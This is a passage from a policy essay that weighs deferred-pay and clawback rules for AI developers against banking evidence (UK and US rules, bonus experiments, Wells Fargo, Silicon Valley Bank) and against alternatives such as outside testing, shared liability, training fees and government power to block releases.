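The offer also works only if developers know how careful they are. A careless developer who believed the risk was 0.5% would accept the offer too, so the escrow would select confident developers as well as careful ones.

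The lab could not easily correct such mistakes by looking at past releases. According to Noe and Young, an investor who starts with an open mind needs about 38 years of unbroken success to be 95% sure that a fund manager who beats the market by 8% a year is skilled and not just lucky. Carefulness is even harder to judge from results when failures are rare. A lab that initially thought a developer equally likely to have a 0.5% or a 2% risk per release would need about 194 releases without a severe failure to be 95% sure that the developer was careful. It would also have to wait for any hidden failures in those releases to surface.

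*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* is more optimistic about deferral in finance. It describes a contract that removes the temptation to gamble by adjusting the payment dates to the manager's accumulated results. While the manager waits, the promised pay is always worth at least as much as another employer would offer, so the manager has no reason to leave or renegotiate. The contract works because gambling can mislead investors only until the manager's true skill shows in the returns. A fund produces new returns every day, but a lab may release only a few major models a year, so a developer could retire long before the results showed whether they had been careful.

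However, labs may need separation less than hedge-fund investors do. An investor who sees only returns has to decide whom to trust with the money. A lab can watch its developers work, and it mainly needs deferred pay for alignment, to give a developer who suspects a defect a reason to look for it. In the model, $20 million of shares at risk is enough of a reason if the testing costs the developer less than $315,000, while a $1 million bonus is enough only if the testing costs less than $15,000.

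## What deferral and clawback rules have done in banking

Banks offer some evidence of how the threat of losing pay works in practice. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries have made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses, and some have also required clawback clauses.

### The UK rules

The UK acted first, in 2010, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* The UK rules cover "material risk takers", employees who can seriously affect a bank's safety because of their seniority or the size of the positions they can take. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) counted 4,914 of them at six large UK banks in 2019.

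The original rules made banks defer at least 40% of a risk taker's bonus for a minimum of three to five years, and most banks chose three. The share was 60% for directors of significant firms and for anyone with a bonus above £500,000. At least half of the bonus had to consist of shares or similar securities. In 2016 regulators raised the minimum wait to seven years for the most senior managers and five for some other senior staff, and kept it at three for everyone else. Banks could also claw back bonuses for seven years, or for ten in some circumstances for the most senior managers.

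These periods applied to a fairly small part of pay, so they were less severe than they sound. Between 2014 and 2019, the average risk taker in the study earned a bonus of about £375,000 on top of £412,000 in fixed pay. A bank that deferred 40% of that bonus could cancel £150,000, about a fifth of the year's pay. It could recover the rest of the bonus only through clawback.

In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years for all risk takers. The PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also let senior managers' deferred bonuses start to vest after one year instead of three, in its policy statement *PS21/25* (2025). The 60% rate now applies only to the part of a bonus above £660,000. The table shows how much of a highly paid senior manager's £1 million bonus a bank must still hold if it defers the minimum amount and pays it out in equal instalments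 as early as the rules allow.

| Time since the award | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 year | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 years | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 years | £240,000 | £0 |
| 7 years | £0 | £0 |

The regulators wanted UK rules to resemble those of other financial centres and to help banks attract staff. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) adds that the change should help reverse a drift towards fixed pay, which banks cannot cut as easily as bonuses after a failure.

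The PRA found that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three, so it turned down a request for a three-year minimum. The 70% figure is probably too high because it leaves out failures that are still hidden. Even so, it is a much better basis for setting a holding period than anyone has for AI models.

The four-year rule is weaker than it looks because deferred pay vests in instalments. If a failure surfaces after three and a half years, the bank can cancel only £117,000 of the £1 million, compared with £480,000 under the old rule. The regulators expect banks to stop deferred pay from vesting while its recipient is under investigation. They also let a bank cut any bonus it still holds, whichever year the bonus was for. A manager who earned £1 million every year would have about £1.17 million outstanding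 just after each award, and about £351,000 two years after leaving.

### The US rule

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the crisis, also required six federal agencies to write a joint rule against bonuses that encourage excessive risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. Congress set a deadline of April 2011, according to Thomson Reuters, and the agencies missed it.

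Six US agencies proposed a rule on incentive pay in 2016, and four of them proposed the same text again in May 2024. JD Supra's *Agencies Issue Joint Proposal to Curb Incentive-Based Compensation* explains that the rule would have required the largest institutions to defer bonuses and make them subject to forfeiture and clawback. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join the 2024 proposal. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, would not proceed without them.

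In the memo *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (Reed, 2025), the FDIC's acting general counsel asked the agency's board to withdraw its permission to publish the proposal. *Reg Flex Agenda* (Dunshee, 2025) reported that the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda by September 2025. The law required all six agencies to agree, which in effect gave each of them a veto.

### Two experiments on bonuses

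It is hard to observe how a pay rule changes an individual banker's decisions, so researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics tested bonus rules in a laboratory. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which each participant first invested an imaginary inheritance. This choice earned no bonus and showed how much risk people would take with their own money.

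The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three bonus schemes and asked them, this time for real money, to choose investments for an imaginary bank. In a separate task, participants could do tedious sums, and each correct answer revealed another investment to choose from. The sums represented the work of searching for better projects.

| Scheme | Bonus on a profitable investment | Participants who attempted no sums |
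|---|---|---|
| Proportional | In proportion to the return | 9% |
| Bonus cap | The same, up to a maximum | Nearly 20% |
| Malus | The same, but only if the investment did not fail in the next period | 7% |

People with a proportional bonus took more risk for the bank than they had with their inheritance. People whose bonuses were capped or subject to malus chose high-risk investments less often than the proportional group. The cap may have discouraged effort, but malus did not seem to.

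The researchers then paid the bonus only if the return met a high target. All three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. A likely reason is that malus can deter people only if they have a bonus to lose. Under a high target, a safe investment may earn no bonus, so a participant gives up little by gambling.

In 2020, Harris, Tanaka and Soane published a related experiment with 253 participants. Malus and a cap again reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a participant's own results. When participants had to beat their peers, they took more risk, and both restrictions were much less effective. Participants took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

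AI labs compete closely, so the result on peers may matter to them. A bonus for releasing a model before a rival does would resemble the scheme that weakened malus. If everyone on a project instead lost their bonus after a severe failure, the scheme would resemble the team condition. It might also suit a release that many people shaped, because nobody would have to decide whose change caused the failure.

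The experiments are good evidence that the structure of a bonus can change people's choices, because random assignment prevented cautious people from picking the cautious scheme. They are little help in estimating how large the effect would be on a banker or an engineer. Volunteers in such experiments are often students, and the participants had no careers at stake. Harris and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions from games with small sums. Larger sums might make people more careful, but a penalty that may come in four years could affect them less than one in the experiments, where participants quickly learned whether they had kept their bonuses.

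### Spindler's case against long-term pay

The legal scholar James Spindler doubts that deferral and clawback change much. His paper *Hidden Costs of Mandatory Long-Term Compensation* (2012) responds to proposals by other US academics. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried wanted companies to stop executives from selling their shares for several years, and to hold bonuses in trust so that later losses could reduce them. Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano wanted executives to keep their shares until after retirement.

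Spindler's argument about clawbacks uses a hypothetical executive who could earn $10 a year elsewhere. He can either work honestly or fake good first-year results that collapse in the second year. He will work honestly only if cheating would cost him at least $4.

| Pay each year | Two years of honest work | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of $6, bonus of $4 for good results | $10 + $10 = $20 | $10 + $6 = $16 |
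| Salary of $8, bonus of $2, penalty of $2 for a reversal | $10 + $10 = $20 | $10 + $6 = $16 |
| Salary of $9, bonus of $1, penalty of $1 for a reversal | $10 + $10 = $20 | $10 + $8 = $18 |

The first scheme has no clawback and the second does, but they pay the same amounts. The third has a clawback and still fails to deter cheating. Whether a scheme deters cheating depends on the gap between the pay for success and the pay for failure, which can come from a large bonus or from a smaller bonus with a penalty. The size of that gap follows the same formula as the reward for Noe and Young's risk manager. Spindler concludes that if the law required clawbacks, companies would mostly respond by moving pay from bonuses into salaries.

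The two schemes differ if the executive resigns after one year. In the first, the only punishment for cheating is the loss of the second year's bonus, so he keeps $10 whether he cheated or not. In the second, the company can still pursue him for the $2 penalty. A clawback is therefore useful when a failure surfaces after the employee has left, as could easily happen with a latent defect in an AI model. Bebchuk and Fried's trust would make the penalty easier to collect.

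Spindler also argues that a ban on selling shares makes little difference unless it is long compared with the executive's time in the job. He imagines a manager who works for five years, earns one share a year, and can sell each share either at once or only after three years. The table shows how many shares she still expects to sell, and so how many would gain or lose value because of her work.

| Year in the job | Shares she can sell at once | Shares she must hold for three years |
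|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |

Comparing the same year under both schemes suggests that they differ substantially. The restriction never reduces the number of shares the manager has at stake, and it quadruples that number in her last year, when a manager who can sell at once has least reason to worry about what happens later. Spindler sees the schemes as largely alike because the manager's incentive in the fourth year with the restriction equals her incentive in the first year without it.

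He is more persuasive about the drawbacks. Uncertainty about a share's price grows with the square root of the waiting time, so a manager who dislikes risk will want more shares in return for waiting. She might also postpone a useful project or hold back good news until closer to the date she can sell. Long-term results can even hide ability, because a good manager whose project later fails through bad luck ends up with the same share price as a bad one.

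However, Spindler accepts that we can learn nothing from early results if a bad manager can fake them and they always reverse later. Oz's fund is close to that case.

### How UK banks adjusted pay

Spindler predicted that companies would move money from bonuses into fixed pay, and they did so under a different rule, the bonus cap. From 2014 until 2023, the UK limited a risk taker's bonus to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. Using regulators' data from 2014 to 2019, Sakalauskaite and Harris could follow about 60% of the risk takers at the six banks for at least three years.

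Among people whose bonuses had reached 175% to 200% of fixed pay, near the cap, fixed pay grew around 5% more in the following year than among colleagues whose bonuses were between 100% and 175%. Their ratio of bonus to fixed pay grew about 12 percentage points less, and their total pay did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Most of the extra fixed pay came as role-based allowances, which banks pay in cash and cannot claw back. The cap therefore reduced the part of pay that a later failure could affect, although only about 4% of risk takers were that close to it.

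Longer deferral had a different effect. The 2016 change lengthened deferral for some risk takers but not for others at the same bank, so Sakalauskaite and Harris could compare the two groups before and after it. Total pay rose more for those with longer deferral. Their bonuses did not shrink relative to fixed pay, which counts against Spindler's prediction, at least for deferral.

The banks did find another way to soften the rule. Before 2016 they had deferred, on average, about 5% of bonuses beyond what the law required. They cut this extra amount by nearly half for the people who now had to wait longer for their deferred pay.

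The rise in pay may have had other causes. The people who had to wait longer were more senior, and in the same year the UK introduced a regime that made top managers personally accountable for their areas. But pay also rose for people who faced the longer wait and were not covered by the new regime. Across everyone who had to wait longer, pay grew faster in 2016 than in the years just before and after. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) conclude only that the results give "some support" to the theory that banks compensate staff for waiting.

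Since 2025, UK banks have been allowed to compensate staff for the holding period by paying dividends or interest on deferred shares. An AI lab should probably expect to compensate its staff for a holding period too.

### Whether banks became safer

The best field evidence that pay rules reduced risk comes from the UK's 2010 code. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, measured how much companies added to the risk of a wider financial crisis and how vulnerable they were to one. After 2010, both measures rose less for UK banks than for other UK companies. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out, so the rules may have made the job less attractive.

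This result supports the code as a whole, but not deferral in particular. The code also required banks to pay part of each bonus in shares, and governments were tightening many other banking rules at the time. Kleymenova and Tuna's comparison with companies outside banking cannot fully separate the effects of pay rules from those of other rules that applied only to banks. Their comparison also covers general financial risk, whereas the worry about a Taleb distribution is that risk looks low until the loss arrives.

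The evidence is even thinner for individual decisions. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, in *Does the bonus cap work?*, found no study that had clearly identified how the cap changed risk-taking by individual bankers. They also point out that, in theory, a bank that wants risk can offset a clawback rule by making bonuses rise more steeply with its share price.

### How often banks take pay back

Banks have used the milder tools far more than clawback. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which succeeded the Financial Stability Forum, has tracked the use of all these tools since the crisis. FSB (2017) found that banks mostly preferred to reduce the bonus they were about to award, and that malus was still rare in many countries. By 2021 malus had become common, but the FSB reported that clawback was "not widespread".

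Reducing the current year's bonus is simple, but it works only if the failure is known before the bank awards that bonus. Malus gives the bank more time to act. In the FSB's *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024), only three jurisdictions reported great difficulty with malus, but authorities named clawback as the hardest tool to apply. Executives from major financial firms told the FSB that clawback was overrated and that there was little evidence of its use.

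Some countries' labour laws stop an employer from reclaiming pay it has already awarded. Elsewhere, the employer may need a court to settle how much the employee owes and how to treat the tax, which can take years. The employer also has to show that a particular person was at fault, often after that person has left. One firm said it had won such cases, but a developer who knew this record would reasonably think a failure much more likely than having to repay a bonus.

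### Wells Fargo

The US bank Wells Fargo clawed back an unusually large amount of pay, including $75 million from top executives. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank paid $185 million in fines and settled a class-action lawsuit for $110 million, according to MPR News' *Wells Fargo claws back $75 million from top execs in sales scandal* (2017). About 5,300 employees lost their jobs, according to KQED's *Wells Fargo Claws Back $75 Million More From 2 Executives*.

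The bank's board took back pay from two executives in two rounds, which Fortune (2017) set out.

| Executive | First round | April 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | $41 million | $28 million | $69 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of community banking | $19 million | $47 million | $66 million |

*Wells Fargo to Claw Back $75 Million over Incentive Pay Scandal* (Miller, 2017) called this the largest forced return of pay in banking history. Even so, the executives kept a lot. According to NPR's *Wells Fargo Claws Back $75 Million More From 2 Executives* (2017), Tolstedt had been due to leave with $124.6 million in shares and options, so she may have kept nearly half. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Stumpf of gaining more than $200 million as the sales practices raised the bank's share price. If she was right, he gave up about a third of that.

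Tolstedt's $47 million consisted of stock options, which the bank could cancel without asking her for money, so it was not a clawback in the strict sense. Stumpf's $28 million came from past pay and was closer to a true clawback.

The board justified the $47 million by deciding, after Tolstedt left, that it had had grounds to fire her. It had been slower to act while she worked there. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that directors pressed Stumpf to remove her in late 2015, but he refused, calling her "the best banker in America".

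Several conditions made recovery easier than it might be at an AI lab. Wells Fargo survived the scandal and still controlled much of the pay. The board's investigation identified two senior people, and public anger gave the directors a strong reason to act. Personal fines took much longer. American Banker's *FDIC sues 17 former SVB leaders for negligence leading to failure* reports that a US regulator fined three other former Wells Fargo executives a total of $18.5 million shortly before the change of administration in January 2025, more than seven years after the board's report.

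### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lacked most of these advantages. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds without protecting itself against rising interest rates, and it failed on 10 March 2023 after rates rose. It was then the 16th largest bank in the United States, according to The D&O Diary's *FDIC Files Liability Action Against Former SVB Executives* (2025).

The bank could have cut its executives' pay before it failed. The FSB reports that the bank's pay committee knew of weaknesses in risk management but did not reduce bonuses. The executives already earned less than their peers at other banks, and the committee feared that they would leave. AI labs that compete for a small number of researchers could easily face the same choice between cutting pay and keeping staff.

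*The Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act of 2023* (Office of Senator Cortez Masto, 2023), a summary of a bill that followed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, reports that chief executive Greg Becker received $9.9 million for 2022, including a $1.5 million cash bonus. Other top executives together received nearly $17 million. Executives had also reportedly sold $84 million of shares. Fortune (2023) reported that the bank paid its annual bonuses hours before regulators took control, and that one congressman wanted depositors to receive the $3.6 million from a share sale in the preceding weeks.

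The executives did lose nearly all the value of any shares they still held, but that prospect had not stopped them from taking the risk. The FDIC took over the failed bank's affairs, so pursuing the executives became its job rather than the bank's.

In January 2025, almost two years after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the FDIC sued 17 of its former executives and directors. The suit seeks damages for negligence and breach of duty rather than the return of bonuses. Besides the bond losses, the FDIC objects to a $294 million dividend the bank paid its parent company less than three months before failing, according to Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025).

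A judge let the case proceed in October 2025. The following February, another judge ruled that the FDIC could pursue the former officers for ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove than gross negligence. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) put the amount in dispute at $1.7 billion. Nearly three years after the bank paid its last bonuses, the court had not decided whether any of the officers owed anything.

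## What happens when the employer gains from the risk

Wells Fargo's directors had good reason to take pay back, since the bank had paid for the scandal. Oz's investors would have had an even better reason, because they bore his entire loss. A lab's owners may have little reason to take pay back if a risky release makes them money and most of the harm falls on other people.

Suppose a release would earn the owners $5 billion but has a 2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. If the owners would have to pay for only $100 billion of that harm, the release is worth about $3 billion to them on average, while it costs outsiders about $18 billion. The owners would want their staff to go ahead, and they could undo a pay rule that discouraged it. The $49 million penalty that would stop a self-interested developer from backing the release costs the developer only about $1 million on average.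 So the owners could offer each of 1,000 developers an extra $1 million to release the model and still expect to gain $2 billion.

### Shareholders write the contract

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, study this problem in a model of a bank. The bank's manager chooses how much care to take over risk. More care lowers the chance of failure in every later year, but shareholders cannot observe it. Shareholders want some care, because a failure ends their profits, but they want less than society does, because lenders expect taxpayers to cover their losses and so lend to the bank at low interest rates even when it is risky.

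1. Shareholders work out the cheapest contract for each level of care. It has no salary, only a bonus that the manager receives on a set date if the bank has survived. A later date gives a stronger incentive, because carelessness has had longer to cause a failure. It also costs more, because the manager is less patient than the shareholders and wants compensation for waiting.
2. Shareholders choose the level of care that leaves them with the most profit after paying the manager.
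3. A regulator sets a minimum wait for bonuses. Contracts that would have paid out sooner become dearer, and shareholders choose again.

Hoffmann and colleagues compare the extra cost to a tax. A tax on every contract reduces profits but does not necessarily make the bank safer. Risk falls only if the rule lowers the cost of rewarding careful behaviour relative to the cost of rewarding careless behaviour.

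If other employers would pay the manager well, her package has to be worth a certain amount however much care she takes. Shareholders can then get more care most cheaply by making her wait longer for the same value. Contracts for careful managers therefore already pay out late, so a moderate minimum wait raises the cost only of contracts for less careful managers, and shareholders respond by asking for more care.

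If her outside option is poor, shareholders can also get more care with a larger bonus. In that case, even a moderate rule may backfire, depending on how quickly failures reveal carelessness.

### Why a long wait can backfire

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the effect reverses. The manager could earn $1 million elsewhere, and each year of waiting reduces the value of pay by 5% more for her than for the shareholders. The chance of failure is the same every year, so the strength of her incentive depends on the amount at risk multiplied by the wait. She must have $1 million at risk for three years to take ordinary care, and for four years to take extra care.

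| Minimum wait | Salary in the ordinary-care package | Bonus in the ordinary-care package | Cost to shareholders of moving to extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 after 3 years | $59,600 |
| 4 years | $250,000 | $750,000 after 4 years | $55,400 |
| 7 years | $571,000 | $429,000 after 7 years | $59,900 |
| 10 years | $700,000 | $300,000 after 10 years | $64,900 |

Salaries and bonuses are valued at what they are worth to the manager when she signs. The four-year rule raises the cost of the ordinary-care package to shareholders by about $4,200 and leaves the cost of the extra-care package unchanged. Shareholders who would gain $57,000 from extra care would therefore pay for it only under the rule.

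Under the ten-year rule, both packages cost more. Extra care now requires a $400,000 bonus instead of $300,000, and a larger bonus is more expensive to delay. Shareholders who gain $62,000 from extra care would pay for it without any rule, but under this one they settle for ordinary care. In the full model, the care that shareholders choose to pay for falls to zero as the minimum wait grows without limit, whatever the manager's outside option.

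The effects in this example are small because shareholders can replace part of the bonus with salary. Requiring clawback on bonuses alone adds nothing in the model, because the manager already loses the bonus if the bank fails and the clawback doesn't touch the salary. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest treating a rise in salaries after a deferral rule as a sign that the required deferral is too long. When the UK lengthened deferral in 2016, bonuses did not shrink relative to fixed pay, so the new periods may not have been too long.

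A clawback that also covers salary is much stronger. If the manager had to leave the whole $1 million at risk for four years, she would have a reason to take extra care even if the shareholders didn't want it, and they could no longer write a contract for ordinary care. But the regulator would still have to choose the right period, which requires knowing how quickly carelessness leads to failures.

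### Applying the model to AI labs

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote about banks, so applying their work to AI labs is an inference. The labs seem to meet the condition under which moderate deferral works best, because their researchers have excellent job options elsewhere. Trout notes that California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave when the board tried to remove Altman as chief executive.

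Failures that surface slowly seem to require long holding periods. In the model, whether a period is too long depends on how long the employer would have made staff wait anyway. OpenAI chose to pay its GPT-5 bonuses over two years. A four-year rule might be a moderate change from that, but a ten-year rule probably would not be. A holding period long enough to catch most latent failures could therefore make owners less willing to pay for care.

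This conclusion may not hold if failures surface much more slowly at labs than at banks. An owner who wanted careful staff would then choose a late payment date even if no rule required it, and seven years might count as moderate. The model's main results also assume that the benefit of waiting for more information does not grow too quickly compared with the cost. A defect that could not appear for three years would violate that assumption.

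AI labs do not have insured deposits, and nobody knows whether a government would rescue one. But Hoffmann and colleagues find much the same results when shareholders ignore harm to other people for reasons other than bailouts. A more important difference is that the bank's failure ends its profits and reveals the manager's carelessness at the same time. A lab might cause a disaster and stay in business, so its owners could have less reason than the bank's owners to want any care.

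An industry-wide rule could also weaken the outside options that make moderate deferral work, because a rival's offer would be worth less to an impatient researcher if every lab had to hold back pay. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the same effect between two competing banks. The effect would be weaker if researchers could easily move abroad or to an exempt start-up, as bankers can move to hedge funds.

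Shifting pay into salary would also work a little differently at a lab. Shares make up much of what staff earn, so a lab could give them some shares with no conditions attached. A rule that covered only "bonuses" would miss these shares.

Finally, some labs may have owners or directors who want more care than the market rewards. A mandatory rule could help them, because a lab that was alone in adopting a strict clause might lose staff to its competitors. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a related possibility, in which regulation lets a board commit to long-term contracts it could not otherwise promise to honour. The model's pessimistic conclusion applies mainly to labs whose owners are content with the risk.

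### Harm larger than the company

A company can be judgment-proof too, and its owners then have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic that costly, a developer worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in late November 2026, could pay for less than a tenth of the damage even if it gave up everything it had.

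The problem is less serious for smaller disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, about 8% of Anthropic's value. But a company doesn't hold its full value in cash, and that value might fall sharply just when victims were trying to collect.

Insurance adds little to what a developer could pay after a catastrophe. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only about a quarter of 1% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are some of the disasters people fear most from AI.

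A developer with plenty of money may also avoid paying. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that AI companies use contracts to push responsibility onto the smaller businesses that build on their models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish who is liable. Owners may therefore expect to pay for only a small share of the harm, even when the company could afford all of it.

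### Competition between labs

Trout thinks competition may be a bigger problem than a lack of assets. Suppose a lab could delay a release by a month to run more tests, but would lose $2 billion of business to a competitor. If the competitor's model is about as good, customers lose little from the delay, but the lab's owners lose $2 billion. They will weigh that loss against whatever harm they expect to pay for.

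Competition encourages some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so a lab that solves this problem gains business. But customers cannot easily tell which lab has done more to prevent rare catastrophes, so Trout expects labs to spend too little on preventing them. The evidence includes news reports of labs rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Both fit the argument, though neither shows how much research would be enough.

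Friedman describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma: every lab might prefer to slow down, but none can trust the others to do the same. He quotes Musk, who described himself as "dragging my feet" on AI until he decided that others would build it anyway. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means for a slowdown, though it did not ask for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone.

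A clawback clause at a single lab has the same weakness. If it makes staff more cautious, the lab releases later and its competitors gain. A clause that applied to every lab would avoid this problem, but each lab's owners would still have a reason to weaken it.

### Acting on the company or the release

Hoffmann and colleagues see bad pay contracts as a symptom of what shareholders want. For banks, they would start with rules that make shareholders put up more of their own money, because shareholders with more to lose will themselves ask for more care. They would use moderate deferral of pay only as a supplement. Several proposals for AI likewise target the company or the release rather than employees' pay.

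| Measure | When it takes effect | Whether it can still deter harm larger than the company |
|---|---|---|
| Clawback from staff | After a failure surfaces | Hardly |
| Outside testing | Before release, or during use | Yes, if someone acts on the findings |
| Liability shared among labs | After a failure surfaces | Yes, up to what all the labs can pay |
| Government indemnity with fees | Before training | Yes |
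| Power to block a release | Before release, or during use | Yes |

#### Outside testing

Foster and Young conclude that deferral and clawbacks can stop fund managers from gaming their pay only if investors also see the managers' positions and strategies. Transparency can expose a risk before it causes a loss, while a clawback has to wait for the loss to happen.

The closest counterpart for AI is testing by outsiders. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's full risk report, test its most capable models, question its staff and publish an assessment. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

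The main objection is that access to a model reveals much less than access to a fund's positions. An option contract states when the seller must pay and how much, but a model's weights don't list the harm it might do, and testers can find only what they think to look for. Outside testing would therefore be better at catching a developer who hides a known danger than at finding a danger nobody has recognised.

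The findings also need to reach someone who can act on them, since members of the public, unlike Oz's investors, cannot withdraw. Governments may not want the findings published either. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says US officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations.

#### Liability shared among labs

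Friedman proposes that if a lab causes more damage than it can pay for, the other leading labs should have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. If a disaster cost $2 trillion and the responsible lab could pay $500 billion, a competitor with a 20% share of the remaining $1.5 trillion would owe $300 billion.

Unlike a clawback, this makes far more money available than one company has, and it gives each lab a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. Labs might agree on common standards, share safety research or insist on audits. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so they could do this without legal risk.

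A lab might take less care if it expected its competitors to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is to make the lab that caused the harm pay everything it can first, which would leave it no better off than it is now. But he notes that bankruptcy might destroy a lab that was doing valuable safety work or send its staff to a more reckless one. He considers other triggers for the competitors' payments, such as a fixed sum, and suggests that the lab could repay its competitors over time.

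How the labs divide the bill also matters. Friedman suggests measuring risk with a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are easy to check, but they mostly measure a lab's size. A careful lab could owe as much as a careless one of the same size, and the bill would then give it little extra reason to make its own models safer.

The scheme also depends on courts finding the first lab liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make this easier by holding developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

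#### A fee before training

A government could instead charge for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run and the government covers disasters that private insurers cannot. If experts thought a model had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. A developer that halved the risk would save $500 million immediately, even if no disaster ever happened.

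The government collects the fee while the company still has money, whereas a company may be unable to pay a penalty after a catastrophe. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. But the fee could still discourage developers from risking one.

The weakness of Trout's proposal is that nobody has reliable odds for setting the fee. Trout would survey experts, including developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests having independent experts greatly outnumber them, leaving out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, and fining anyone who colludes.

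These precautions might produce honest answers, but the experts could still all be wrong. The fee must also reflect how carefully each developer manages risk. Trout criticises the US nuclear programme for setting fees by a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. A fee based only on computing power would repeat that mistake. Trout recommends linking the fee to computing power but also refers to individual fees for developers. Only individual fees would reward a developer for being more careful than its competitors.

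#### Power to block a release

All these financial measures depend on people responding to money, and a developer who believes that a release will save humanity from a less careful competitor may not. Anthropic therefore proposes that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases directly. This power would restrain owners who gain from the risk and staff who do not care about losing their pay. It could also prevent a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to collect a penalty.

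Anthropic proposes applying the rules only to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. A government agency could act if a company had not published the required reports, if its evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Depending on the version lawmakers chose, the agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

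The strongest objection to letting a government block dangerous AI is that it may use the power badly. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei argued for this power in an essay on 10 June. Two days later the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. Nolan describes the government's restrictions that summer as having "few rules or transparency". Even a well-meant order can deprive people of a useful product for weeks.

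Anthropic suggests several safeguards, including making the agency go to court and treating all models of similar ability alike. Another would let the agency intervene only over one of the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. That would make arbitrary orders less likely, but it could also prevent the agency from acting if it suspected a danger that the company and its evaluator had missed.

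Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its dominance. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, so it had interests to protect. But the rules' size thresholds would exempt most smaller competitors, and The Next Web points out in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the rules would apply to Anthropic itself.

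Power over releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic's framework would make developers report on unusually risky models they use internally, but its proposed bans apply mainly to models companies deploy.

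## What a clawback clause for AI developers would have to specify

A lab that wanted its staff to be more careful could put conditions on their pay without waiting for a government to regulate releases, but it would need to do so before awarding the pay. *Clawbacks* (Cherry and Wong, 2009) argues that clauses written in advance work better than attempts to recover money afterwards. After AIG paid $165 million in bonuses following its government rescue, the House of Representatives passed a 90% tax on them. The tax was legally doubtful, and months later the Senate had not acted.

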